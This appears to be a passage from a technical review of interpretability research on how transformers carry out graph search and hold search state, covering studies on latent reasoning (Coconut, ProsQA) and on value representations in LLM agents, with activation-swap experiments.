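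We could not see this in the model's output, because the only possible move from node 1 is to node 2. The output would be informative if the start node had two children, each beginning a chain of eight nodes, a₁ to a₈ and b₁ to b₈. In the source graph, the chains swap their last three nodes, so a₅ leads to b₆ and b₅ leads to a₆. If the base goal is a₈ and the source goal is b₈, the correct move is to a₁ in both graphs. After we copy the sets for a₅ and b₅ from the source run into the base run, a model that moves to the child whose set contains the goal should choose b₁.

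Each node appears once for every edge it belongs to, so the researcher would have to replace the node's set at every position that names it. The two edge lists should also have the same order, because in some merges the model finds the next node by its place in the list. Up to 31% of merges in the best model did not use the largest sets available, so the reconstruction for that particular input would give a better prediction than the idealised table.

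### Climbing a tree one level per layer

An earlier experiment did copy state between runs. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model with one attention head per layer to find the path from the root of a 16-node binary tree to one of its leaves. The model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

In a tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent, so a search that moves upward from the goal always has a single node in its frontier. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model searches this way, which they call backward chaining. The first layer copies each parent's name to the position of its child and copies the goal to the final position. Each later layer looks up the parent of the last node found and adds it at the final position, so the model can move up at most five edges.

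To test this account they used causal scrubbing, a method introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. The researcher replaces a component's activations with those from a different input for which the hypothesis says they mean the same thing. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour should not change. With L for the model's average error (its loss), the score is

score = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

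where L_random is the loss of a model that gives every answer the same probability. If the losses were 0.1 for the normal model, 0.45 after the replacement and 3.6 for the random one, the score would be 3.15/3.5, or 90%.

According to the hypothesis, the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues paired trees that had the same node three edges above the goal and copied the head's output from one to the other, then did the equivalent for the other layers. Performance stayed close to 100% of normal for paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, replacing the outputs of the first four layers still mostly preserved performance, but replacing those of the last two made the model confidently give wrong answers.

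This is strong evidence that, on short paths, the only part of a head's output that matters is the node it is supposed to hold. However, a head that the model ignored would also pass. An interchange intervention with a different node tests for this. Suppose the base path is A→B→C→D→E→F and the tree has another branch, A→P→Q→R. The layer 3 head should write D, two edges above the goal F. If we replace its output with one from a tree where it writes R, the next layers should look up Q and then P, and the model should move from A to P instead of B.

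For paths longer than five edges, the model also uses what Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, which are positions whose own content it no longer needs, such as commas. At each one, the model picks a node in the tree and climbs from there before it has read the goal. If the final position holds B→C→G and a register token holds A→E→B, the last layers can join them into a path from A to G. This is similar to path merging, but only some positions hold partial paths, and these paths grow by one edge per layer until the model joins them. After layer 4, a linear probe could read the partial paths with an F1 score of 93%, which reflects both missed and false detections.

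The researchers then replaced the activations of the register tokens after layer 4 with those from another tree, in 10 runs of 1,000 examples each. They measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct next node to the other tree's answer. The swap had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, almost none at five and a significant effect beyond that. Backward chaining predicts this dependence on path length. But the researchers did not predict a new answer for each pair of trees, so the experiment shows that the partial paths matter but not exactly how the model joins them. The last two layers also favour children of the current node that are not leaves, a shortcut that often gives the right move on long paths.

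Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. They report that other orders seem to produce similar mechanisms, though sometimes with different register tokens.

### How far each layer reaches

Later work reports several rates of spread. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) studied questions that require following several relations in a row. The models looked up the relations one after another through the layers, and intervening on the second item had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3. By contrast, *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proved that a transformer can learn to double the distance at each layer by joining two stretches of equal length.

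Attention can even triple the number of steps each set covers. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the problem of deciding whether two nodes of an undirected graph are connected. If every node's set covers r steps, the sets of two nodes up to 2r steps apart can overlap. A position that attends to every set overlapping its own and copies it then covers 3r steps. This works because nodes with overlapping sets are always connected in an undirected graph. It can fail in a directed graph, where two nodes can both lead to a third without leading to each other.

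Ye and colleagues proved that this method handles distances of up to 3^L in a simplified transformer with L layers, and that no non-negative weights can do better on every graph. Two layers would therefore be enough for the chain of eight nodes if its edges were undirected. However, trained models do not always learn the method. Ordinary two-layer transformers were almost perfect on random 20-node graphs like those in training but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate 10-node chains, although no distance in those graphs exceeds the two-layer limit of nine. Training on graphs with distances beyond the limit had favoured a shortcut, which was to predict that two nodes are connected if both have many edges. When the researchers trained only on graphs within the limit, the models learned the exact algorithm.

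Accuracy at long distances can also overstate what a model has learned. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), models trained on chains of up to 40 relations did well on chains of 80, which suggested that they were joining many relations per layer. The researchers then copied activations from a run on one 60-relation question into a run on another. Only activations near the end of the sequence had a large effect. The models had learned to predict the answer from the last few relations, so the researchers had to redesign the data so that a short ending no longer determined the answer.

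Some models may have no reachable sets to swap. For example, *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer that finds shortest paths using distances between its internal representations of edges. In models that do merge information, the right layer for a swap may depend on the graph. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) found that merging moves to later layers as graphs become denser.

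### When the search state is in the text

A model that writes out its steps can store part of its search state in the text. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a follow-up to Brinkmann and colleagues' study, a one-layer transformer finds a path in a tree by writing the route from the goal up to the root and then reversing it.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) analyses depth-first search on directed graphs that may contain cycles. Its two-layer transformer writes down every node it moves to, including when it backtracks, and has no separate visited set. The first layer pairs each written node with the one before it. In the second layer, one attention head adds c₁ to the score of every child of the current node and subtracts c₁ from the score of every node already in the text. Another head adds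 a smaller amount, c₂, to the score of the node from which the search first reached the current one. The model therefore moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise backtracks.

To change one entry of the visited set, a researcher would have to change the activations at the positions that record the visit. Suppose node 1 has children 2, 3 and 4, and the search has gone from 1 to 2 and back, so 3 and 4 both score c₁. If we replace the activations for the move to 2 with those for a move to 3, node 3 becomes visited and node 2 available again. But the next position still records a return from 2, with no matching move to 2 to cancel it, so node 2 scores c₁ + c₂ and the model ranks it above node 4. If we also replace that position's activations with those for a return from 3, nodes 2 and 4 tie, as they should.

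Ma and Sojoudi also proved that deeper versions can look ahead using stored sets. For an edge u→v, the position that names v holds the sets of nodes reachable from u and from v. After layer 2, the sets cover one step. Their range then doubles at each layer except the last, which checks whether the goal is in v's set. With k layers, the model can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 5 for five layers and 9 for six, so it would need six layers to find node 8 from node 1 in the eight-node chain. The effect of a swap should therefore spread by doubling here too, although the sets belong to edges instead of nodes.

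The proof about training covers only the two-layer model, with its first layer fixed in advance and trained on relabelled copies of a single graph. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the trained weights eventually gave a correct move in all 64,325 test states, taken from 300 random graphs. For the deeper models, Ma and Sojoudi proved that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

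## Frontiers held in the vectors of latent reasoning models

The graph transformers either found a path in a single pass through their layers or wrote out each step as text. Latent reasoning models make several passes before they answer, feeding the vector from each pass back in as the next input instead of writing a word. If this vector contained the frontier of a search, a researcher could swap the whole frontier by copying one vector.

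An ordinary language model ends each pass with a vector from which it calculates a probability for every word. It chooses a word, looks up that word's embedding (the vector that represents it) and uses that as its next input. Coconut, a training method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to skip these steps and use the output vector itself as the next input. Researchers call such a vector a continuous thought, or a thought for short. After a fixed number of thoughts, the model answers in words.

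Most experiments on search in these models use ProsQA, a set of puzzles made of sentences such as "Every dax is a wug". Each sentence gives one edge of a directed graph. The question names a start node and two candidates, and the model has to decide which candidate the start leads to, so guessing is right half the time. A model that writes its steps has to follow one branch at a time and may pick the wrong one, whereas a vector could in principle represent several branches at once.

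### A sum of the nodes reached so far

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can search this way. In their construction, the thought after c passes is

thought = (1/√|V|) × Σ u_v

where V is the set of nodes within c edges of the start, |V| is the number of nodes in it, and the sum adds up their embeddings u_v. All embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The inner product of the thought with a node's embedding is therefore 1/√|V| if the search has reached the node and 0 if it hasn't, so each entry of the set can be read from the vector separately.

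The network computes the next thought from the current one in three steps:

1. The prompt lists each edge as a source node, a target node and a marker. The first layer copies the names of both nodes to the marker.
2. In the second layer, the thought attends to the markers whose source node is in its sum, and adds the corresponding target nodes.
3. A final block removes any node whose weight is below a threshold and gives all the others equal weight.

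After the last thought, the model answers with the candidate that has the larger weight.

V corresponds to the visited set of breadth-first search, not to the frontier. The construction doesn't need a separate frontier, because it expands every visited node again at each step. This repeats work but adds no wrong nodes.

A follow-up on training, *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), gives a more general rule for a simplified network without the final block. If λ_v is the weight of node v in the current thought, its weight in the next one is

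β_v = λ_v + μ × (sum of λ_u over all edges u→v)

The first term carries over the old weight, and the second expands the search by one edge. The number μ measures how strongly the thought attends to edges that begin at a node it contains. The rule holds for any positive starting weights, so it also predicts the effect of changing a weight.

Suppose the edges are r→a, r→b, a→c, b→d and c→e, the search starts at r with weight 1, and μ is 1.

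| After thought | r | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If μ is very large, nodes with many incoming edges dominate the sum and the search loses other branches. Zhu and colleagues proved that ordinary Coconut training keeps μ from growing without limit unless the correct next node has the most incoming edges from nodes already reached. In their experiment, a measured stand-in for μ levelled off after about 125 rounds of training. The trained model chose the right candidate in 96.2% of test problems. It had also learned a reusable step, since after training with at most two thoughts it already attended to the right edges on its third and fourth thoughts.

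### What the inner products show

To find out whether training produces such sums, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA problems with paths of three or four edges. It solved nearly all of them. With written-out steps, the same network solved about 75% and a 12-layer version solved 83%.

The inner product of each thought with a node's embedding was clearly higher for nodes that the search should have reached than for the rest. Among these, it was higher for frontier nodes than for nodes reached earlier, and highest for the node on the correct path. Attention scores followed the same order. When the model produced its third thought, they averaged 0.08 for edges from unreached nodes, 0.38 for edges from reached nodes, 0.67 for edges from the frontier and 1.67 for the edge on the correct path.

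The construction weights all nodes equally, so the extra weight on the frontier doesn't follow from it. Under the expansion rule with μ = 1, the newest node, e, has less weight than the nodes before it. It would be the heaviest at the third thought only if μ were above 3. Zhu and colleagues suggest the training as one explanation. At stage i, the model had to name the i-th node of the correct path after i thoughts, which rewards thoughts that resemble frontier nodes. When they instead trained a model to name a random frontier node at each stage, the inner products were similar.

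The inner products could instead show an uncertain guess about the next node. A model that can't yet tell which branch is correct will give some probability to each possible next node, and its output vector will resemble all of them. Later passes may or may not use that guess to continue the search.

### The same pattern without recurrence

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pattern depends on the recurrence. They trained a control model in the same stages as Coconut but replaced the thoughts with learned filler tokens, so no vector went from one pass to the next. Both models started from GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model with 12 layers.

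The study measured how much probability each model gave to the nodes at depth k after k thoughts. In Coconut, the probability of nodes that lead to the answer rose with each thought and the uncertainty fell, which earlier work had taken as a sign of breadth-first search. The control produced the same pattern. Another version still fed vectors back into the model but mixed up the order of the training stages, and it showed the reverse pattern. The pattern therefore depended more on the training stages than on feeding vectors back.

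Next, they removed the thoughts when testing the models.

| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts | ProsQA, thoughts removed | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Filler-token control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut needed its thoughts for arithmetic but hardly needed them for the graph task. Similarly, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on ProsQA was 99.6% with or without thoughts.

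Aswal and colleagues also performed interchange interventions on pairs of ProsQA problems with different answers, measuring how far the output moved towards the source problem's answer. Copying activations from the prompt moved it a long way, but copying activations from the thoughts did not, even when they copied all the thought positions together. On arithmetic problems, copying all the thoughts moved Coconut's output further than any other swap they tried.

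The null result on graphs is not decisive. In the weighted-sum construction, the model answers by comparing the two candidates in the base question. If the source question has different candidates, even a working search would not be expected to give the source's answer after the swap. The removal experiment is stronger evidence, since a model that depended on the thoughts for its search would fail without them.

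Aswal and colleagues also found the directions in each thought to which the training loss was most sensitive, and multiplied the thought's component along them by up to 100. In Coconut and the control, the largest factors changed answers on the graph task significantly more often than the same factors applied along random directions. Thoughts can therefore affect the model's answers without being necessary for them, although amplification this large pushes the activations far outside their normal range.

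### Models that need their thoughts

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, compared pretrained models with models trained from random weights.

| Model | Starting weights | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers | pretrained | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | pretrained | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | pretrained | 100.0% | 100.0% |
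| 2 layers | random | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 4 layers | random | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| 8 layers | random | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers | random | 91.2% | 34.1% |

In the pretrained GPT-2, the final answer dominated the decoded probabilities from before the first thought through to the last. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the model finds the answer in one pass and then copies it from thought to thought. In the two-layer model trained from scratch, the correct next node had the highest probability at each intermediate step, but its wrong neighbours kept a substantial share, as in Zhu and colleagues' account.

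Some of the scores without thoughts are far below 50%, so these models must often have named neither candidate. Part of the drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar input, in which an answer is requested immediately after the question, rather than from the loss of the search. Besides having different starting weights, the models trained from scratch used a simplified version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens and never had to write out a complete path. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between the two groups, since the largest model trained from scratch had the same depth and width as GPT-2.

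Pretraining itself may make models less likely to hold sums of nodes in their vectors. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the pretrained model Pythia-1B equal mixtures of several words' embeddings, its uncertainty collapsed in the last layers, as if it had selected one word. The uncertainty stayed high when the model had random weights, and the collapse developed gradually across checkpoints from Pythia's training.

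Width mattered more than depth. At about 15 million parameters, a 2-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers reached 96.0%, while a 12-layer model with vectors of 320 numbers reached 72.4%, only slightly above its 70.0% without thoughts. No model with vectors of 64 numbers or fewer exceeded 68.3%. This fits the weighted-sum account, because a narrow vector has fewer independent directions for separate nodes. Zhu and colleagues' construction reserves space for three copies of the vocabulary, so 40 tokens require at least 120 numbers, although they note that a trained network could pack the information more tightly.

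### Matched graphs that differ at one depth

Some researchers have changed individual thoughts instead of removing them all. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats each thought as a variable in a causal model and measures how a change at one step affects later ones. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) copies activations from a run with a correct answer into a run on altered input. To test for a frontier, the base and source inputs also need to differ at a known point in the search, so that one can predict from the algorithm when a swap should start to have an effect.

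Cheng and Zhang (2026) designed such a test in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*. They trained five versions of a four-layer transformer from scratch on 400,000 problems like those in ProsQA, with paths of three to six edges. They then tested the models on paths of up to twelve edges.

| Version | What happens between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| Direct | nothing |
| Chain-of-thought | the model writes out the path |
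| Pause-token | the model processes six identical filler tokens |
| Full-latent | the model produces six thoughts, then answers with the prompt still available |
| Bottleneck-latent | the model produces six thoughts, then answers from the thoughts alone |

Unlike Coconut, the latent versions received no training on intermediate steps. The bottleneck version has access to the graph while it produces its thoughts but not while it answers, so it can't compute the answer from the prompt at that point, as the pretrained models may have done.

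Every version except the direct one did well on paths of up to six edges. On longer paths, the two latent versions did best and the chain-of-thought version did worst, even though it had been shown the correct steps. Further tests showed that the direct and pause-token versions used a shortcut, tending to choose the candidate with fewer incoming edges, and that the chain-of-thought version chose its first step partly by counting edges. The latent versions relied on these cues much less.

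For the swap, Cheng and Zhang paired each graph with a copy in which two edges at the same depth exchanged destinations. One edge is on the path from the start to the answer, and the other is on a matching path to the wrong candidate. The copy has the same start, node names, sentence order and number of edges at each node, but its start leads to the other candidate.

For example, the base graph could have two chains of eight edges, a₀→a₁→…→a₈ and b₀→b₁→…→b₈. The question is whether a₀ leads to a₈ or b₈. The source graph replaces the edges a₃→a₄ and b₃→b₄ with a₃→b₄ and b₃→a₄, so the answer changes from a₈ to b₈. We copy one thought from the source run into the base run, leave the base prompt in place, and let the model compute the remaining thoughts and the answer.

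If a thought holds the frontier of a search from a₀, the algorithm predicts the following.

| Edges followed before the copy | Frontier in base run | Frontier in source run | Answer after the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a₂ | a₂ | a₈ |
| 3 | a₃ | a₃ | a₈ |
| 4 | a₄ | b₄ | b₈ |
| 6 | a₆ | b₆ | b₈ |

Before the search passes the exchanged edges, both runs have the same frontier, so copying it changes nothing. After that, the copied frontier is on the b chain, and the base graph leads from there to b₈. In general, if we exchange the edges at depth d, copying the frontier should have an effect only once the search has followed d edges. If we plot the effect for every depth and every thought, the effective combinations should therefore form a triangle.

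Other explanations predict different shapes. If the model computed its answer in one pass and then carried it forward, a copied thought would affect the answer at the same steps for every depth. If the model searched backwards from the candidates, it would reach the deepest exchange first, which would reverse the triangle. If the copy merely disrupted the model, it would choose between the candidates at random and change its answer about half the time at every depth.

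### The triangular pattern

In the bottleneck version, the triangle appeared clearly on problems with eight edges. The distance between the two runs' thoughts also grew in this order, increasing later for deeper exchanges. Cheng and Zhang subtracted the distance at the first thought from all later distances, so this measure doesn't show how much the runs differed at the beginning. Measuring the copy's effect on the answer doesn't require this subtraction.

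The triangle was less clear in the full-latent version, which can still read the prompt when it answers. It could use the base graph to check or replace what the copied thought contains. The bottleneck version can't do this when it answers, but it reads all six thoughts, and those before the copied one still come from the unaltered run. This may be one reason a copy never redirected every answer.

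The pause-token version showed no triangle, but its design makes an effect unlikely whatever the model computes. Its six filler inputs are the same for every problem, so copying one changes nothing. Copying the final output at one of these positions would also change little, because later positions attend only to activations from that position's earlier layers. A fair comparison would copy the activations of every layer at a position.

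The model had only six thoughts for paths of up to twelve edges, so on the longest paths it had to average at least two edges per thought. Cheng and Zhang call the computation a "soft" loop for this reason. The bottleneck version's accuracy stayed about the same with five or seven thoughts instead of six, whereas the full-latent version did worse with five and the pause-token version did worse with seven. If each thought covered exactly two edges, exchanges at depths 3 and 4 would take effect at the same thought, so the edge of the triangle would be a staircase. Any test that reads the frontier after a swap has to allow for thoughts that cover more than one edge.

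The triangle is good evidence that the thoughts carry the progress of a forward search, but it doesn't settle whether they hold a frontier or the whole set of nodes reached. In the example above, the set in the source run after four edges is a₀ to a₃ and b₄. In the base graph, a₃ leads to a₄, so a model that expands every node in its set would eventually reach both candidates, b₈ after eight edges and a₈ after nine or more, depending on when the copy took place. A model that expands only the frontier would reach b₈ but never a₈. Giving the model extra thoughts after the swap could therefore show whether it expands the whole set or only the frontier.

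### Eight components that carry the search

Cheng and Zhang then looked for the parts of the bottleneck version that compute each thought from the previous one. Each of the model's four layers has five components, which are four attention heads and one MLP (a block that processes each position separately). They removed components one at a time by replacing their outputs with averages, and stopped at eight, when removing any more would have changed the model's choices or its confidence too much. On new problems with seven to twelve edges, the reduced model agreed with the full one 90.9% of the time, compared with 55.8% for random sets of eight components.

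Agreement on ordinary problems doesn't guarantee that the eight components respond to a swap as the full model does, so the intervention was repeated on problems of eight edges with a swap at depth 4. At the most effective step, copying a thought increased the share of source answers by 69.9% in the full model and 63.9% in the reduced one. Random sets of eight components showed almost no effect. The 69.9% increase is also larger than would be expected if the swap only confused the model into guessing between the candidates.

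One attention head in the last layer finds the edges, apparently by matching their source and retrieving their target, as the second layer does in Zhu and colleagues' construction. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position to determine where to attend, then collects a value from there. Exchanging the first nodes of two sentences affected the answer mainly through this head's keys, while exchanging the second nodes affected it mainly through the values. The MLP in the same layer helps combine the retrieved information with the existing thought. Its response to the head's output moved the later thoughts towards the other chain, but changing the MLP's response alone had little effect.

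Another experiment made two changes that should cancel each other. The first gave the attention heads queries from a search that began at the other chain's start. The second gave them the candidates' keys from a graph in which the chains had exchanged endpoints. Each change alone weakened the model's preference for the correct candidate, but making both restored it. Damage to the model could explain the weaker preference, but it could hardly explain why making both changes restored it.

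### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The models that did not need their thoughts were all pretrained and could use the prompt when they answered, whereas those that needed their thoughts started from random weights. The clearest evidence of a search comes from one of the latter, which has no access to the prompt when it answers. In Cheng and Zhang's study, restoring that access made the triangle less clear, although both latent versions had the same training data and number of layers.

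The puzzles may also help explain why removing a pretrained model's thoughts did no harm. Cheng and Zhang found that ProsQA's graph generator tends to give the correct candidate fewer incoming edges than the wrong one, a cue the model could use without searching. The model could also have run a complete search within its 12 layers. Repeating the matched-graph swap on a pretrained Coconut model would show whether its thoughts carry a search that the model doesn't need, but nobody has done this yet.

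The positive result is limited too, because it comes from a small model on artificial graphs, with a design that forces all information through the thoughts. The swap also replaced the entire vector, so it can't show that each node has its own entry, just as a whole-array swap on a grid can't.

### Copying one node of the sum

Under the weighted-sum claim, the entry for node a is the part of the thought that lies along a's embedding. A researcher can therefore test a single node by copying only that part, as with a direction found by a probe.

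We can add a second chain, s→x→y→z, to the earlier graph and ask whether r leads to e or z. The source graph swaps the destinations of r→a and s→x, giving r→x and s→a. After the first thought, the base sum contains r, a and b, and the source sum contains r, x and b. The sums differ in their entries for a and x, and we can copy either or both from the source to the base. The expansion rule with μ = 1 gives these weights after two more thoughts.

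| Entries copied | Weight of e | Weight of z | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | e |
| a only | 0 | 0 | no preference |
| x only | 1 | 1 | no preference |
| a and x | 0 | 1 | z |

Copying both entries should have the same effect as copying the whole vector. If copying the whole vector redirected the answer but copying these two entries did not, the thought would encode the search in some other form. The researcher can't judge the two middle rows from the answer alone and would also have to read the weights. Copying only a's entry should lower the weights of a and c by 1 each after the next thought. After the thought that follows, the weights of a, c and e should be lower by 1, 2 and 1, respectively. The weights of b and d should not change, apart from any rescaling of the whole vector.

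The test would also distinguish the weighted sum from breadth-first search with a separate visited set. When we copy a's entry, a drops out of the sum, but r remains and still leads to a in the base graph. The next thought therefore adds a again, and e arrives one thought late. In breadth-first search, removing a from the frontier while it remains in the visited set would permanently lose that branch. Running one extra thought before the answer would show which happens.

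In the nearest existing experiment, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*) replaced a thought in Zhu and colleagues' model with the embedding of that thought's most strongly supported node, removing everything else. The model then took noticeably longer to reach the correct answer. A random change of the same size had much less effect, which suggests that the other nodes in the sum matter.

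However, a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions is nearly at right angles to every node's embedding, with a typical overlap of about 0.04, so this control leaves the weights almost unchanged. The expansion rule also predicts more than an average delay. The search should continue on time if the remaining node is on the correct path, and otherwise lose that path unless the model can recover it from earlier thoughts. Separating these two cases would make the experiment a much sharper test of the sum.

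Work on another kind of model suggests that changing part of a vector can be precise enough. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied a model that follows chains of relations between entities, using facts stored in its weights. They used a probe to find the part of the state that held the current entity, then replaced only that part, at a single position, with the corresponding part from another run. The later entities and the final answer changed to follow the new chain. When the other run had reached the same entity by a different route and the remaining relations were the same, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases.

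That model follows one chain, so its state has only one current entity to replace, whereas testing for a frontier requires several entries that can change independently. The two-layer model of Zhu and colleagues is the best place to try this. Its inner products suggest a direction for each node, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' results indicate that such a model needs its thoughts. But the embeddings may capture only part of what the network uses. If copying components along them fails, the researcher should try directions fitted by distributed alignment search before rejecting the weighted-sum hypothesis.

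## Move values in language-model agents

A language-model agent on a grid chooses one move at a time. To choose well, it needs only a small part of a value map, one number for each cell it could enter next. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for these numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers could read the numbers accurately, but the models often moved as if they weren't using them.

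### Distances on a partly known map

Luo and colleagues used 1,400 maps of 5×5 cells. At each step the agent saw only the four neighbouring cells, and the prompt listed the goal and everything revealed so far, so the model didn't have to remember the map. The agent had 24 steps to reach the goal. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 12.6% of maps, GPT-OSS-20B on 54.6% and Qwen2.5-32B on 58.1%. In 81.2% of its runs, the 7B model alternated between the same two actions at least once.

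The value of a move a from state s is the negative of the distance that remains after it:

V(s, a) = −d(s_a, goal)

Here s_a is the cell the move leads to, and d is the shortest distance on the map known so far, counting unrevealed cells as free. Suppose the agent is at (4,2), the goal is at (1,2) and the only known wall is at (3,2). Moving left or right leaves 4 moves to the goal. Moving down leaves 6, because the agent then has to go around the wall. Manhattan distance, the difference in rows plus the difference in columns, is 4 after any of the three moves.

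At each layer, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. It has four outputs, one per move:

v̂ = W h + b

Luo and colleagues used 1,200 maps for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, and checked whether the probe ranked the best move first. The probe became accurate well before the last layer, and it also ranked moves correctly in states where a known wall makes Manhattan distance misleading. Another probe used the same vector to predict the distance from each of the 25 cells, and it also did much better than Manhattan distance where walls force a detour. These distances form a whole value map, but Luo and colleagues never intervened on it.

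Manhattan distance, which ignores walls, is a fairly weak baseline because the prompt describes the walls and the activations preserve that description. A linear probe correctly recovered the status of all 25 cells in 72% to 80% of states. The distance probe could therefore be doing some of the route-finding itself. Training the same probe directly on the map and the goal would show how much.

### Correct values and wrong moves

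Luo and colleagues then compared the probe's first choice with the model's move in the same states.

| Model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

For the 7B model, the probe ranked the best move first in 97.9% of states, but the model chose it in only 41.4%. Luo and colleagues call this mismatch value-policy dissociation. A researcher who looked only at the decoding results would probably have concluded that the model picks its moves from an accurate set of distances.

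The table rules out the simplest account, that the model always takes the move with the shortest decoded distance, but it doesn't show how the model chooses instead. Some of the "wrong" moves may be defensible, since the prompt describes unknown cells as neither free nor blocked, while the target distances treat them as free. A cautious agent would sometimes prefer a longer route through known cells. GPT-OSS-20B also writes some reasoning before it moves, and the probe reads the activations before that reasoning begins, so the error could arise during the reasoning.

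Other work has found similar gaps. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) compares the action values that models calculate in writing with the actions they then choose, and describes a "knowing-doing gap". In strategic games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares a model's winnings with what it would have won by playing the best response to its decoded beliefs. That comparison needs no intervention, so it doesn't depend on whether the probe found the activations the model uses.

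### Two ways to change a value

Luo and colleagues edited the activations at the last token of the prompt to test whether the values could influence the moves. Let a⁺ be the move the probe ranks highest and a⁻ the model's original move. The target change, δv, lowers the decoded distance for a⁺ by half a step and raises it for a⁻ by the same amount. A strength, α, multiplies the edit.

The first method uses the probe's own weights:

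d_probe = Wᵀ (W Wᵀ)† δv

The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. The formula gives the smallest edit that produces the requested change in all four outputs, much like the smallest edits to the Sokoban agent's plan.

The second method, Natural Value Transport (NVT), learns how activations change when the values change. Luo and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked or free. For each pair i, they recorded the difference in activations, Δh_i, and the difference in the four decoded distances, Δv_i, after subtracting the average across the moves. They then fitted a matrix B that predicts the first from the second:

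B = argmin Σ ‖Δh_i − B Δv_i‖² + λ‖B‖²

d_NVT = B δv

The λ term keeps the entries of B small.

The methods can differ even in a network with two units. Suppose the probe reads only the first unit, later layers use only the second to choose the move, and both units rise by 1 whenever a new wall adds one step to a distance. The probe's edit is (1, 0), which leaves the move unchanged, while NVT learns (1, 1), which can change it. Even if the move changes, the second unit might encode the wall's position or a preference for a particular move rather than a distance.

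Luo and colleagues measured how much the log-probability of a⁺ rose relative to that of a⁻ as they increased α from 0 to 16. The probe's edit had little effect at any layer. When they enlarged it to the size of the NVT edit, it worked at some layers, but these layers formed no consistent pattern across the tasks. NVT had a more consistent effect, concentrated in the later layers of all three models. Neither random edits of the same size nor NVT fitted to shuffled pairings of Δh and Δv reproduced this pattern.

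These controls show that the direction of the edit matters, not just its size, but they don't establish that the direction represents value. Adding a wall often changes the model's preferred move as well as the distances, so by the later layers Δh probably includes that change of preference. Shuffling the pairs also removes the link between the change of preference and Δv, so the control can't distinguish a representation of value from one of move preference.

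### Effects on whole runs

Luo and colleagues next applied NVT at every decision in each run. The probe identified the best move from one layer, and NVT edited the activations at another. For the 7B model, these were layers 19 and 21.

They ran the same kind of experiment in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product and buys it. They estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue from there 40 times and averaging the final reward, which ranges from 0 to 1. A probe then predicted which of two products had the higher value with about 80% accuracy. In 39.8% to 43.9% of comparisons, only the probe was right. Here they fitted NVT to the differences between two products on the same page instead of to matched prompts.

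| Model | Grid success | Grid runs with a loop | WebShop reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 85% → 64% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 43% → 38% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 41% → 32% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

The grid results come from 100 test maps, so the gain for GPT-OSS-20B is only six maps. The 7B model's gain is more convincing, but its 30% success rate is still low for an agent guided by such an accurate probe. The edits changed 24.2% of its decisions, whereas the probe had found a better move in more than half of the states in the earlier comparison. Luo and colleagues also replaced any move off the grid or into a known wall with the highest-scoring valid move. If only the edited runs used this rule, it could explain part of the improvement.

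### From matched prompts to a real swap

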